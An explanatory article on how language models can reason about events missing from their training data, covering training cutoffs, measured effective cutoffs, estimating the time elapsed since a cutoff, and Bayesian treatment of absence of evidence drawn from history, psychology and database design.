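# Reasoning about events absent from an AI model's training data or records

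## What is missing from a model's knowledge, and why?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Most of what it can state about the world comes from a large body of text that its developer collected before release, and that collection stops at some date. People then use the model for months or years and ask it about current laws, prices and officeholders. Where the model has no data, it can decline to answer, look the matter up, or infer what has probably happened. Historians and insurers routinely make such inferences from incomplete files, but a language model has the added difficulty that it is often wrong about where its data stops.

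### How facts get into a model

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over the collected text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. To complete "The capital of Peru is", the model needs parameters that encode something about Peru. It therefore picks up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text, and the developer has no index for checking whether it has picked up a given fact. A fact repeated in thousands of documents leaves a strong trace in the parameters, while one that appears in a single document may leave none. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on instructions and preferences to make it a usable assistant. Anthropic (2026) says its Claude models are trained on public internet text, public and private datasets, some user data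 and synthetic text from other models, all filtered and with repeated documents removed.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or no text. Developers could in principle keep training the model on newer text, but *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is impractical for large models and can damage what a model has already learned, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Developers therefore rarely make major updates to a released model before its successor comes out.

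A model can still receive later information through the text it is given while in use. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation, may state today's date or a recent fact. A search tool fetches web pages and adds them to that text. Neither is part of the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists web search and file search as separate tools, and Anthropic's *Models overview* notes that an administrator can disable web search. Without such help, the model answers closed-book, from training alone. Even with search, a model may fail to recognise that a question depends on the date, or may get back incomplete results, as Pęzik and colleagues observe.

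### Three kinds of gap

The most familiar gap is the period after the training cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose data appears to end in autumn 2023, whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood need intervention. The European Union had made that value its biological limit in February 2024. The model answered from older, less protective American thresholds and gave no sign of uncertainty. The question didn't mention a date, which makes such errors easy to miss.

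A model's knowledge also has gaps well before the cutoff, where nobody wrote an event down or too few people did. For example, the minutes of a parish council's 1987 vote to move a footpath may exist only on paper, or on one web page that a crawler copied once. In either case, the model may have no usable information about the vote.

A model's record of its own actions can also have gaps. A model that works as an agent for hours or days depends on logs, stored notes and the limited amount of text it can process at once. Software trims that text as it grows. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists compaction (replacing earlier parts of a session with a summary), the clearing of old tool results, and a memory tool for notes. If an agent sends an invoice on Monday and the software clears the confirmation on Tuesday, nothing in the remaining text shows on Wednesday whether the invoice went out.

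In each of these cases the system finds no trace of an event, which could mean that the event did not happen, that it happened and nobody recorded it, or that somebody recorded it and the model did not learn it. The third case is more common than one might suppose. Google declares the same cutoff, August 2024, for two sizes of its Gemma 3 model. Pęzik and colleagues tested both on questions about dated news events, scoring answers from 0 to 2. The version with 27 billion parameters averaged 1.11 in its best-covered period, and the version with 4 billion averaged only 0.36. The press had covered those events widely, but the smaller model had failed to retain most of them.

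Detection probability, written *d*, is the chance that an event, had it happened, would appear in what the system knows. It is the product of two chances:

*d* = P(someone recorded it, given that it happened) × P(the system learned it, given that someone recorded it)

Both factors are close to 1 for a national election held two years before the cutoff, but either may be small for the footpath vote. For an election held after the cutoff, the second factor is zero no matter how many newspapers cover the result.

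### Why knowledge runs out before the stated date

A model's knowledge of a subject often ends before its training cutoff. The effective cutoff is the date up to which a model knows a given subject well, and it can differ between subjects within the same model. A user therefore can't look up the training cutoff and assume the model knows about everything earlier.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) defined a model's effective cutoff separately for each source of text. The effective cutoff for Wikipedia, for example, is the date of the Wikipedia version that the model matches most closely. To find that date, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text, which tends to be low on text resembling the model's training data. They discarded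 the most extreme values in each month and averaged the rest, and the month with the lowest average marked the effective cutoff. A parallel test used 500 New York Times articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020.

Three early open models, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, were trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and all three best matched Wikipedia as it stood that month. RedPajamas was trained on data that included a copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from around the middle of 2019, nearly four years earlier.

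Because the RedPajamas data is public, Cheng and colleagues could search it for the reason. They looked for every document that closely resembled one of their Wikipedia pages and matched it to the nearest monthly version. Over 80% of these documents matched versions from before 2023. One cause was failed deduplication. Pipelines meant to remove repeated text missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers, and in RedPajamas even some exact duplicates remained. The other cause was that newer web crawls also contain a lot of old text. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, regularly releases new collections, but a collection from 2023 still contains Wikipedia text dating back to 2016 because old copies remain on other sites.

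A comparison within the Pile supports this explanation. The Pile was built to count the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained without the extra copies, the sharp match to March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. So the number of copies of each version matters, and many old copies can outweigh a single recent one.

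All of this concerns open models that are now several generations old. It is hard to establish whether current systems have the same faults, because developers publish little about their data. According to AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5*, an evaluation of Anthropic's public training summary for that model, the summary describes no individual dataset except Common Crawl. So at least one source used for the older models is still in use, though nobody outside the company can say how much old text gets through the company's filters. Better filtering would not remove the lag entirely, because people go on writing about an event for years, in court reports, encyclopedia entries and anniversary pieces, and there has been no time for such text to accumulate about the last months before any cutoff.

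### Finding a cutoff from the outside

The perplexity test needs access to the probabilities inside a model, which most commercial developers do not provide. LLMLagBench, a benchmark that Pęzik and colleagues built at the University of Lodz, needs only the model's answers. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them. Then they checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713 questions that nobody could have answered accurately before the news broke. They accepted questions such as who was fatally shot outside a New York City hotel on 4 December 2024, and rejected ones such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

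Each model answers all the questions, about seven for each week of the period, and is instructed to write "I don't know" instead of speculating. A second model grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 by its agreement with the reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa was 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers order the grades by event date and run a changepoint algorithm, which looks for dates when the average grade shifts abruptly and does not need the number of shifts to be set in advance. They count refusals separately, because post-training can teach a model to decline questions about a period that its pretraining covered.

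GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how far apart a model's detected, declared and self-reported cutoffs can be. The benchmark detected a single break, in September 2023, where the average grade fell from 0.72 to 0.19. OpenAI's declared cutoff, which Pęzik and colleagues give as July 2024, is ten months later. When they asked the model for its cutoff, it answered September 2021, two years before the detected break. Refusals rose from 5.9% before the break to 32.2% after it, so the model still attempted about two thirds of the later questions, and the average grade of 0.19 means that most of those attempts were wrong. The detected date is somewhat uncertain because the model's knowledge was patchy even before the break, when its average grade was only 0.72. The break may mark where coverage thins out, and the training data may well include some text from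 2024.

Other models show more than one break. Claude Sonnet 4, which has a declared cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first break may reflect separate training phases, with a full round of data up to early 2023 and a more selective update later. This is a reasonable guess, but at least eleven of the models they tested, from nine developers, have a break in the second half of February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same fortnight. Shared web data or a run of harder questions from that month on could explain the coincidence. The later breaks differ from model to model and often fall near the declared date, so they are better evidence of where a particular model's data ends.

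### The dates that developers publish

Developers now state cutoffs in their documentation, though they do not all mean the same thing by the word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The latter comes close to an effective cutoff for the model as a whole. Both dates are June 2026 for Fable 5.1, but they are five months apart on the *Claude Haiku 4.5* page. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* suggests a reason for the gap. The public internet text in the model's training data runs only to February 2025, so any later data presumably came from other sources. Google's *Gemini models* page and the OpenAI page for GPT-6 Astra each give a single date.

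| Model | Developer | Published cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | May 2026 (reliable knowledge) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | February 2025 (reliable knowledge); July 2025 (training data) |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 30 April 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | Google | January 2025 |

The date a user finds depends on where they look. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives only July 2025, the later of the two dates. Willison's *How up to date is Claude's training data* reproduces an early notice about Claude that was vaguer but arguably more informative. It said that the data ran to December 2022 but that the model might know about some events from early 2023.

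A model already lacks knowledge of recent events on the day it is released. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, two months after its cutoff, and has committed not to retire it before September 2027, when its data will be at least fourteen months old. For Haiku 4.5, the time from the end of its reliable knowledge to its earliest possible retirement is more than nineteen months.

### Confidence, base rates and calibration

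The boxer George Foreman died on 21 March 2025. Pęzik and colleagues mention a possible source of grading error: a model is asked when he died and answers that he is still alive as of 2025. That is a sensible conclusion from data that ended in 2024, but it is false. The model could properly have given a probability instead, meaning a degree of confidence between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true).

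A natural starting point for such a number is the base rate, which is how often a given kind of event happens in comparable cases. For Foreman, that might be the share of men his age who die within a year. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model gives a 95% probability that each of a hundred men is still alive, it is well calibrated if about five of them turn out to have died. A single outcome is very little evidence about calibration, so scoring forecasts requires many outcomes.

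## Can a model tell how much time has passed since its data ended?

The chance that a man of George Foreman's age has died since a model's data ended depends on how long ago that was. To work that out, a model needs to know both when its data ended and today's date. Its parameters cannot contain today's date because they do not change while the model is in use. Without a date in the prompt, a model has no more information about the date a year after release than it had on the first day. It may, however, have learned roughly when its data ends. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) looked for that knowledge in the verbs a model chooses and in its answer when someone asks what year it is.

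### The year implied by verb tense

A writer would continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2060 there" with "will". The Stanford test gives a model the words "In [year] there" for a long run of years and measures the probability of five possible next words: "was" and "were", which count as past, and "is", "are" and "will", which count as present or future. Together, these five words accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average in every model tested. The implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past ones.

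The researchers applied the test to 13 base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. The implied year missed the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, or about 10 months. The Wikipedia method of Cheng and colleagues missed by 2.71 years on the same models. The tense test's year was too early for eight models, right for four and too late for one.

This version of the test works in whole years, so each model's error is 0, 12 or 24 months, and the average of 10 months isn't precise to the month. A version that includes the month, "In [year] [month] there", had an average error of 9 months. More than half of that came from one model, OLMo 2 7B, whose implied date was January 2029, five years after its data ended. The other twelve models were off by less than five months on average.

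The current year implied by a model's choice of tense seems to come directly from its training text. OLMo 2, an open model, is pretrained first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen one. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted which tense followed "In [year] there" in samples of each. The counts implied a current year of 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. Between the stages, the implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

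An appendix to the study reports a test of whether models do better by recalling the latest events they know of. It used 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics, each phrased in three ways. The answer "PyeongChang", for example, implies a date between 2018 and 2021. The base versions of OLMo 2, with data to about 2023, gave the current answer to 4% of the prompts, a real but older answer to 81%, and an invented answer to the rest. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the prompts and gave the current answer to 25%. No model's answers pointed to a single year.

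Another appendix test replaced the year with a named event and again examined the verb's tense. Past tense dominated even for future events. Some of these prompts were ambiguous, since "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles" also fits 1932 and 1984. Both tests used only the two small OLMo 2 models, which may be poor at recalling recent facts.

### Asking for the year directly

The direct test used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers. The base version of OLMo 2 1B gave an average of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, a post-training step in which a developer trains the model on example conversations, the model answered 2023 to all ten prompts. Its data ended in 2023, which was also the most frequent year in the fine-tuning examples.

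To test whether the examples were responsible, the researchers retrained the model on copies with every year shifted by a fixed amount. When they added 200 years, the model answered 2223. When they removed every example containing a year, it answered 2021 every time. Fine-tuning therefore made the answers consistent even without years to copy, but the years in the examples determined which year the model gave.

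Putting a date in the prompt also changes the year a model states. The researchers fine-tuned a version of OLMo 2 1B with a system prompt giving the current year, and tested it with 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the year it had been given in 94.6% of cases. The year implied by its verbs matched in only 1.7% of cases, and always fell between 2019 and 2030. A version without this fine-tuning stated the right year about half the time, and the year implied by its verbs was just as hard to change.

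Measurements inside the larger OLMo 2 model suggest why. Changing its activations along a single direction, at the year's last digit, changed the tense. The researchers found no comparably consistent location for the stated year. When they edited the 1B model's parameters to change the tense year, the tense year came within six years of the target in all eight trials, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

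It is uncertain how far this applies to the large models that people use every day. The 94.6% and 1.7% come from a single model with a billion parameters. The study also tried the prompt on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families, with up to 27 billion parameters. Three of the Qwen models stated the given year every time, but even the largest of the three matched it in tense year in only 53.3% of cases, the highest rate among them. Larger models did not always do better, even on the direct question, which Gemma 3 12B answered correctly 98.6% of the time and Gemma 3 27B only 29.6%.

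The test is also harsher than ordinary use because most of its target years lie decades or centuries from the model's data, whereas a deployed model usually has to adjust by a year or two. The study didn't measure whether a model that chooses tenses as if it were an earlier year also gives wrong answers. A model that reads the date and works out the elapsed time in writing may well get it right, even if it would use the wrong tense after "In 2025 there". Still, a model's ability to repeat the date is poor evidence that it has adjusted anything else.

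Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with financial questions in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. They asked models to predict past figures, such as American inflation in June 2023, and to indicate whether they already knew the outcome. When the prompt told GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to answer as of a date just before the outcome, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%. Its accuracy hardly changed, which indicates that it still had the knowledge.

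### Why models place their cutoffs too early

Models tend to give a cutoff earlier than the real one. Pęzik and colleagues list the developer's cutoff date and the model's own answer for 23 models. Seventeen models gave an earlier date than the developer, six gave the same date, and none gave a later one. The median model's answer was nine months early.

People keep writing about any given month for years, so the last months before a cutoff are thinly covered, and a model can mistake them for a period after its data ended. Verb tense can mislead a model in the same way. Much of the text that says "In 2023 there will be" was written before 2023, while much of the text that says "In 2023 there were" was written in 2024 or later. Data that stops at the end of 2023 lacks that later text, so it overrepresents the future tense in writing about 2023.

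Epidemiologists have to deal with a similar delay. Someone who falls ill on Monday may see a doctor on Thursday, and the laboratory may not report the case until the following week. The latest count therefore looks low even when an outbreak is growing. The usual correction, a form of "nowcasting", divides the number of cases reported so far by the share that normally arrives within that time:

estimated total = reports so far ÷ share expected by now

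If a health office has 40 reports for last week, and half of all cases normally arrive within a week, the estimate is 80.

The same calculation works for text. In the illustrative figures below, the data ends on 31 December 2025 and each month's events will eventually produce about 1,000 documents.

| Month of the events | Documents in the data | Share written by the end of the data | Corrected total |
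|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 550 | 55% | 1,000 |
| September 2025 | 400 | 40% | 1,000 |
| November 2025 | 200 | 20% | 1,000 |
| December 2025 | 50 | 5% | 1,000 |
| January 2026 | 0 | 0% | cannot be calculated |

Placing the cutoff where coverage falls below half its normal level would put it around July, about five months too early. The correction removes that error but is less reliable for later months. If the counts vary at random by about their square root, the June estimate is uncertain by about 40 documents and the December estimate by about 140. The correction can't be applied to January because there are no documents from that month.

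A model cannot count its training documents, so it can apply this reasoning only roughly. If it can recall a few scattered events from some month, its data probably extends at least that far, and the true cutoff is probably later than the point where its knowledge starts to seem thin. Scheduled events are weaker evidence, because a model can know about them in advance. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023. The model normally answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year, but when the system prompt put its cutoff in November, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. That may have been real knowledge, or the model could have guessed the day, since the press had discussed the visit in October.

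Thin data is probably only part of the explanation. GPT-OSS-120B, its smaller version and OpenChat 3.5 all answered September 2021. That was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model whose answers people copied all over the web. Later models may have learned that date as the standard answer to the question.

Models can overstate or understate what they know. Qian and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, which has a published cutoff of December 2023, did no better than chance on financial facts from after mid-2021, but claimed to know such facts from as late as early 2023. GPT-5 correctly answered 61% of the questions whose answers it had denied knowing. A model's account of its own knowledge is therefore a poor substitute for a published cutoff when the prompt gives one.

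### Estimating the gap without a date

Suppose that a model has a reasonable idea of its cutoff and no date in its prompt. It can still work out roughly how long ago its data ended, because developers need time to finish and test a model before release, and people then use it for months. Write *L* for the time from cutoff to release and *U* for the time from release to the present conversation. The gap is

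*G* = *L* + *U*

If *L* is 5 months and use is spread evenly over the next 12 months, *U* averages 6 months. *G* then ranges from 5 to 17 months, with a mean of 11 and a 5 in 12 chance (about 42%) of exceeding a year. A model that treats its cutoff as the present sets *G* to zero, which is impossible on these figures for anyone using the released model.

For example, if a model's training data stops at the end of June 2026, the central estimate of today's date is the end of May 2027. The year is still 2026 only if the gap is under six months, which has a 1 in 12 chance, so the model should be about 92% confident that the year has changed.

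The 5-month lag is an assumption, and the lags of real models provide a rough check on it. Pęzik and colleagues collected the dates in the table for most of the older models. The cutoffs for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 come from Anthropic's help page, and the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from the company's page on that model. *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024) gives the release date for GPT-4o and its lag of seven months. Where a developer names only a month for the cutoff, the lag runs from the end of that month.

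| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Lag in months, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | March 2024 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 1 October 2023 | May 2024 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2024 | 11 |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | February 2025 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | April 2025 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | August 2025 | 12 |
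| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | February 2026 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 |

The median lag is 5.5 months, close to the assumed 5, but lags range from 2 to 12 months. They may also be getting shorter. Paleka and colleagues reported in 2025 that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates, and the three newest models in the table have short lags, though all three come from one developer. A model learns about release lags from text about its predecessors, so it may overestimate its own. With a 2-month lag, the gap would range from 2 to 14 months, with a mean of 8, and the chance that the year had changed in the June example would fall from 92% to 67%.

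The period of use matters at least as much. If people use the model evenly for two years instead of one, the mean gap rises from 11 months to 17. If use declines steadily to nothing over twelve months, the mean falls to 9. With the twelve-month period fixed, letting the lag vary as much as it does in the table raises the standard deviation of the gap from 3.5 months to nearly 5. A reasonable answer is therefore "probably about a year", with anything from six months to a year and a half quite possible.

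### What a date in the prompt should change

When the system prompt gives today's date, the model should use it instead of its estimate. The gap is that date minus the cutoff. With data to the end of June 2026 and a stated date of 15 March 2027, it is eight and a half months. If the date is thirty months after the cutoff, well outside the 5-to-17-month range, the model should still accept it rather than dispute it with the user, as some models do. The range is based on an assumed twelve-month period of use, but some customers keep old models running for years.

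When a model guesses too early a cutoff, the resulting error depends on whether it knows today's date. Suppose a model with data to June 2026 places its cutoff in September 2025. If it is told that the date is March 2027, it will calculate a gap of almost eighteen months, twice the true figure, and will doubt facts it learned from early 2026. If it isn't told the date, its estimate of today's date will be nine months too early. A developer who puts the training cutoff and the current date in the system prompt avoids both errors.

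Other text in the prompt may narrow the range when nobody has stated the date. Paleka and colleagues mention a reported system prompt for Anthropic's Claude, with a cutoff of November 2024, that described Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025. From that, the model could infer that at least seven weeks had passed. A dated email or search result also sets an earliest possible date for the conversation, but not a latest one, since people often ask about old documents. If a model's data ended in June 2026 and the newest file in a conversation is from that October, the gap is at least about four months, and the model still has to estimate the rest from the release lag and the period of use.

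## When is the absence of a record evidence that nothing happened?

After estimating when its data ends, a model still has to interpret the absence of any trace of an event. If someone asks whether a country's finance minister resigned during a particular quarter and the model recalls no resignation, its conclusion should depend on how likely a resignation was beforehand and how likely the model would be to recall one if it had happened.

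### The rule

Write *p* for the prior probability, the chance of the event before anyone considers the missing record, and *d*, as before, for the detection probability. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(event | no record) = P(no record | event) × P(event) ÷ P(no record)

where the upright bar means "given". If the event happened, the chance of having no record of it is 1 − *d*. If it did not happen, there was nothing to record, so the absence is certain. The overall chance of finding no record is therefore *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*), and

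P(event | no record) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose finance ministers resign in one quarter out of ten, so *p* is 0.10. The table shows 1,000 such quarters for three illustrative values of *d*.

| When the quarter fell | *d* | Resigned, record | Resigned, no record | Did not resign | P(resigned, given no record) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well before the cutoff | 0.95 | 95 | 5 | 900 | 5 / 905 = 0.6% |
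| In the thinly covered last months | 0.30 | 30 | 70 | 900 | 70 / 970 = 7.2% |
| After the cutoff | 0 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |

The lack of a record nearly rules out a resignation well before the cutoff, but it isn't evidence about whether one happened after the cutoff, so the model's estimate for that period stays at its initial 10%.

The rule is simpler in odds, the chance that something happened divided by the chance that it did not. Finding no record multiplies the odds by 1 − *d*, so even when *d* is high, a missing record may not rule out an event that was very likely to begin with. If a parliament passes its budget on time nine years out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1. If *d* is 0.95, finding no record cuts them to 0.45 to 1, which still leaves a 31% chance that the budget passed on time.

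The derivation ignores false reports, which do occur. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, mention that Der Spiegel put an obituary of the elder George Bush online in December 2012, almost six years before he died. If non-events produce a false record with probability *f*, the term (1 − *p*) becomes (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). A small *f* barely affects the conclusion drawn from a missing record, but it can matter a good deal when a model does find a record.

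### The slogan about absence of evidence

By the rule above, absence of evidence is some evidence of absence unless *d* is zero. Donald Rumsfeld, as American defence secretary, answered critics of the Iraq war who pointed out that there was no evidence of weapons of mass destruction with the popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Pedersen and Kallestrup are inclined to think he was not entitled to use it. A failed search for weapons is stronger evidence the more likely the searchers were to find any that existed.

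The philosopher Elliott Sober's *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under two rival hypotheses. His main example is a fossil intermediate in form between two living species. If finding one is evidence that the species share an ancestor, then failing to find one must be evidence that they do not, but the two can differ greatly in strength. Suppose a search has a 1 in 100 chance of turning up such a fossil if there was a common ancestor and a 1 in 10,000 chance if there was not. Finding one would favour common ancestry by 100 to 1, while failing to find one would favour separate ancestry by only 1.01 to 1, which a palaeontologist can safely ignore.

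Sober also discusses a fishing example that goes back to the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Suppose every fish in a catch is longer than ten inches. If the net cannot hold shorter fish, the catch is no evidence that the lake has none, because it would have looked the same either way. A training cutoff excludes later events in the same way. A resignation in the year after the cutoff could not have appeared in the data, so the absence of one is no evidence about whether anyone resigned that year.

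### The historian's argument from silence

Historians call it an argument from silence when someone concludes that an event probably never took place because a writer who should have mentioned it did not. The philosopher Timothy McGrew analysed such arguments in Bayesian terms in *The Argument from Silence* (2014). They assume a high *d*, the probability that the writer would have mentioned the event if it had happened. This assumption needs the most scrutiny because people easily overestimate *d*. Pliny the Younger lived through the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 and described it in two long letters, yet neither names Pompeii or Herculaneum.

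The blog Scriptural Mormonism (2024) reproduces a passage in which the historian Gilbert Garraghan explains why sources may not mention an event that happened. News travelled so badly that even people in high office, with every source of information available to them, could go a long time without learning of a major event. Ancient and medieval authors also had their own ideas of what was worth recording, and left out matters that a modern reader would think important.

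A Victorian dispute shows how to check such a claim. In *Supernatural Religion* (1874), Walter Cassels argued from the silence of Eusebius, a fourth-century bishop whose church history describes many earlier writings that are now lost. Where Eusebius did not report that an early Christian author had quoted a particular gospel, Cassels inferred that the author had not known it. J. B. Lightfoot, a Cambridge theologian, replied by checking Eusebius against writings that survive. Eusebius notes that a letter by Polycarp, a second-century bishop, quotes the first letter of Peter, but he does not mention Polycarp's many borrowings from Paul. Eusebius was chiefly interested in quotations from books whose authority Christians disputed, so his silence about an undisputed book was weak evidence that an author had not known it. Lightfoot had in effect measured *d* on cases where he knew the answer,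 and found it low.

A language model has no record of events that the writers of its training text left out. Journalists report plane crashes but not routine landings. Having no record of a crash at a large airport in 2019 is therefore good evidence that none happened, but having no record of a particular safe landing there is no evidence that the plane didn't land safely. Madsen and Yousefi, two behavioural scientists at the London School of Economics, suggest in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* that a source's silence often reflects a conflict between its motives. If a model's only source on a small company is the company's own press releases, the lack of any report that a product failed is weak evidence that it succeeded.

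### "If that were true, I would have heard about it by now"

Most people would say without checking that the Eiffel Tower has not collapsed, because they would have heard if it had. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg named this reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Pedersen and Kallestrup list the five conditions that he considers sufficient for it to be reliable: a source covers the subject, its coverage is reliable, it has had enough time to find out and report, the person has not seen or heard a report, and a report would have reached them if there had been one.

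The first two conditions concern the world, and they are met in much the same cases for a language model as for a newspaper reader. In most countries the press reliably covers finance ministers, but no comparable source covers a parish council that moved a footpath in 1987.

The time available for reports of an event to reach a model ends when its training data ends, while a newspaper reader can keep finding new reports up to the present. If a minister resigned on 25 June 2026 and the data stops on 30 June, the model could learn of the resignation only from text written in those five days, even if someone asks about it in 2028.

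A model can't directly check that no report has arrived, because it has no list of its training documents to consult. It can only try to recall the fact, and recall can fail even when the fact was in the training data. Its denials can therefore be wrong, as GPT-5's often were in tests by Qian and colleagues. When a model says "I have no record of that", the training data may still have contained a report.

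The last condition, which Goldberg calls receptivity, corresponds to the second factor in *d*, the chance that the system learned what somebody recorded. The philosopher Axel Gelfert adds a related requirement called epistemic penetration, which is that the evidence must spread beyond the source that first obtained it. Pedersen and Kallestrup illustrate it with a global news agency that depends on reporters in the field and supplies national agencies. This spread also helps a language model, because each additional outlet that carries a story adds another copy to learn from.

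After the cutoff, receptivity fails completely, so the inference is worthless. It may seem sound partly because the other four conditions are satisfied if the model measures the interval up to the present. The press still exists and still covers ministers, it may have had a year to report the resignation, and the model has seen no report.

Pedersen and Kallestrup state the relation between coverage and evidence as a schema. Within a well-covered subject, for a high proportion of claims, a person has evidence for a claim through the source if and only if the claim is true. If the person has no evidence that the minister resigned, the schema implies that this claim is false. Its negation is then true, so the person has evidence for the negation. Within such a subject, lacking good evidence that she resigned therefore amounts to having good evidence that she did not.

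A model can apply the schema by looking for signs of the opposite, in this case that the minister stayed in office. If the model recalls her presenting a budget that quarter and attending a summit the month after, the period is well covered, and the absence of any record of a resignation is informative. If it recalls nothing she did in those months, in or out of office, it has no grounds for treating the period as covered.

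### How people judge what they ought to remember

Psychologists have studied the same inference in human memory. In *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, Gentner and Collins (1981) describe asking a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was sure he had not, because it was not the kind of thing one forgets. They proposed that the strength of such a conclusion depends on how memorable the event would have been and how much the person knows about the subject.

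In the first experiment, 14 students rated how likely it was that a character had experienced something, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, a niece remembered seeing an oriole and a starling. In some versions, the students learned that she could not remember seeing a robin, a memorable bird, or a wren, a less memorable one. The students read either that she knew a lot about birds or that she was five and knew very little.

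Without information about the character's memory, the average rating over all ten scenarios was 1.26. It fell to −0.78 when the character could not remember the event. An expert's failure to remember lowered the rating much more than a novice's, with averages of −1.46 and −0.10. Memorable items were rated more likely than the others when no memory information was given (2.39 against 0.12), but less likely when the character could not remember them (−0.97 against −0.59), although the latter difference was not statistically significant.

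The rule predicts this kind of reversal. Suppose the niece has an 80% chance of having seen a robin and a 90% chance of remembering it if she did, and that the figures for a wren are 50% and 30%. If she remembers neither, there is a 29% chance that she has seen a robin and a 41% chance that she has seen a wren. The students' ratings are not probabilities, so they match the rule's prediction only in direction. The students were also judging somebody else's memory, because Gentner and Collins had no easy way to manipulate what the students themselves knew.

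The hard part of applying this to a language model is determining whether it is the expert or the novice. Gentner and Collins tested whether people judge expertise by how much else can be recalled about the subject. If they do, failing to remember a sixth animal after recalling five at the zoo should count more than failing to remember a third after recalling two. The second experiment, with another 14 students, found the opposite. Failure to remember lowered the average rating by 1.32 points when the character recalled two items, but by only 0.63 when the character recalled five. Gentner and Collins suspected that the longer list had drawn attention away from what the character knew and towards how likely another item was. The experiment shows that these students did not use recall of related facts to judge expertise, but not that such recall is a bad guide. If a model recalls many events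 from a given month, that is still good evidence that its data covers that month.

### Closed and open worlds

Software designers had to decide what a database should return for a fact it does not contain. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter set out one policy in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1978). Under the closed-world assumption, anything the database does not contain or imply is false. This saves a lot of space, since an airline only has to store the flights it operates, not the many more it doesn't. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is unknown. Designers usually prefer this assumption for knowledge bases with many contributors. If such a knowledge base lists no spouse for a novelist, she may be unmarried, or nobody may have filled in the entry.

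Both policies can be right within a single database. An airline's booking system lists the passengers on each flight and has a field for each passenger's allergies. Nobody can fly without a booking, so a person missing from the list is not booked, and the closed-world assumption is correct. The allergy field is optional, so an empty one usually means the passenger never filled it in, and a steward who took it to mean "no allergies" could do serious harm.

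The closed-world assumption sets *d* to 1 in the rule, so the probability of any unrecorded event falls to zero. The open-world assumption leaves open whether the event happened and gives no probability. A language model's knowledge lies between the two and varies by subject and date. The closed-world assumption is nearly right for the winner of a national election two years before the cutoff but badly wrong for the parish footpath.

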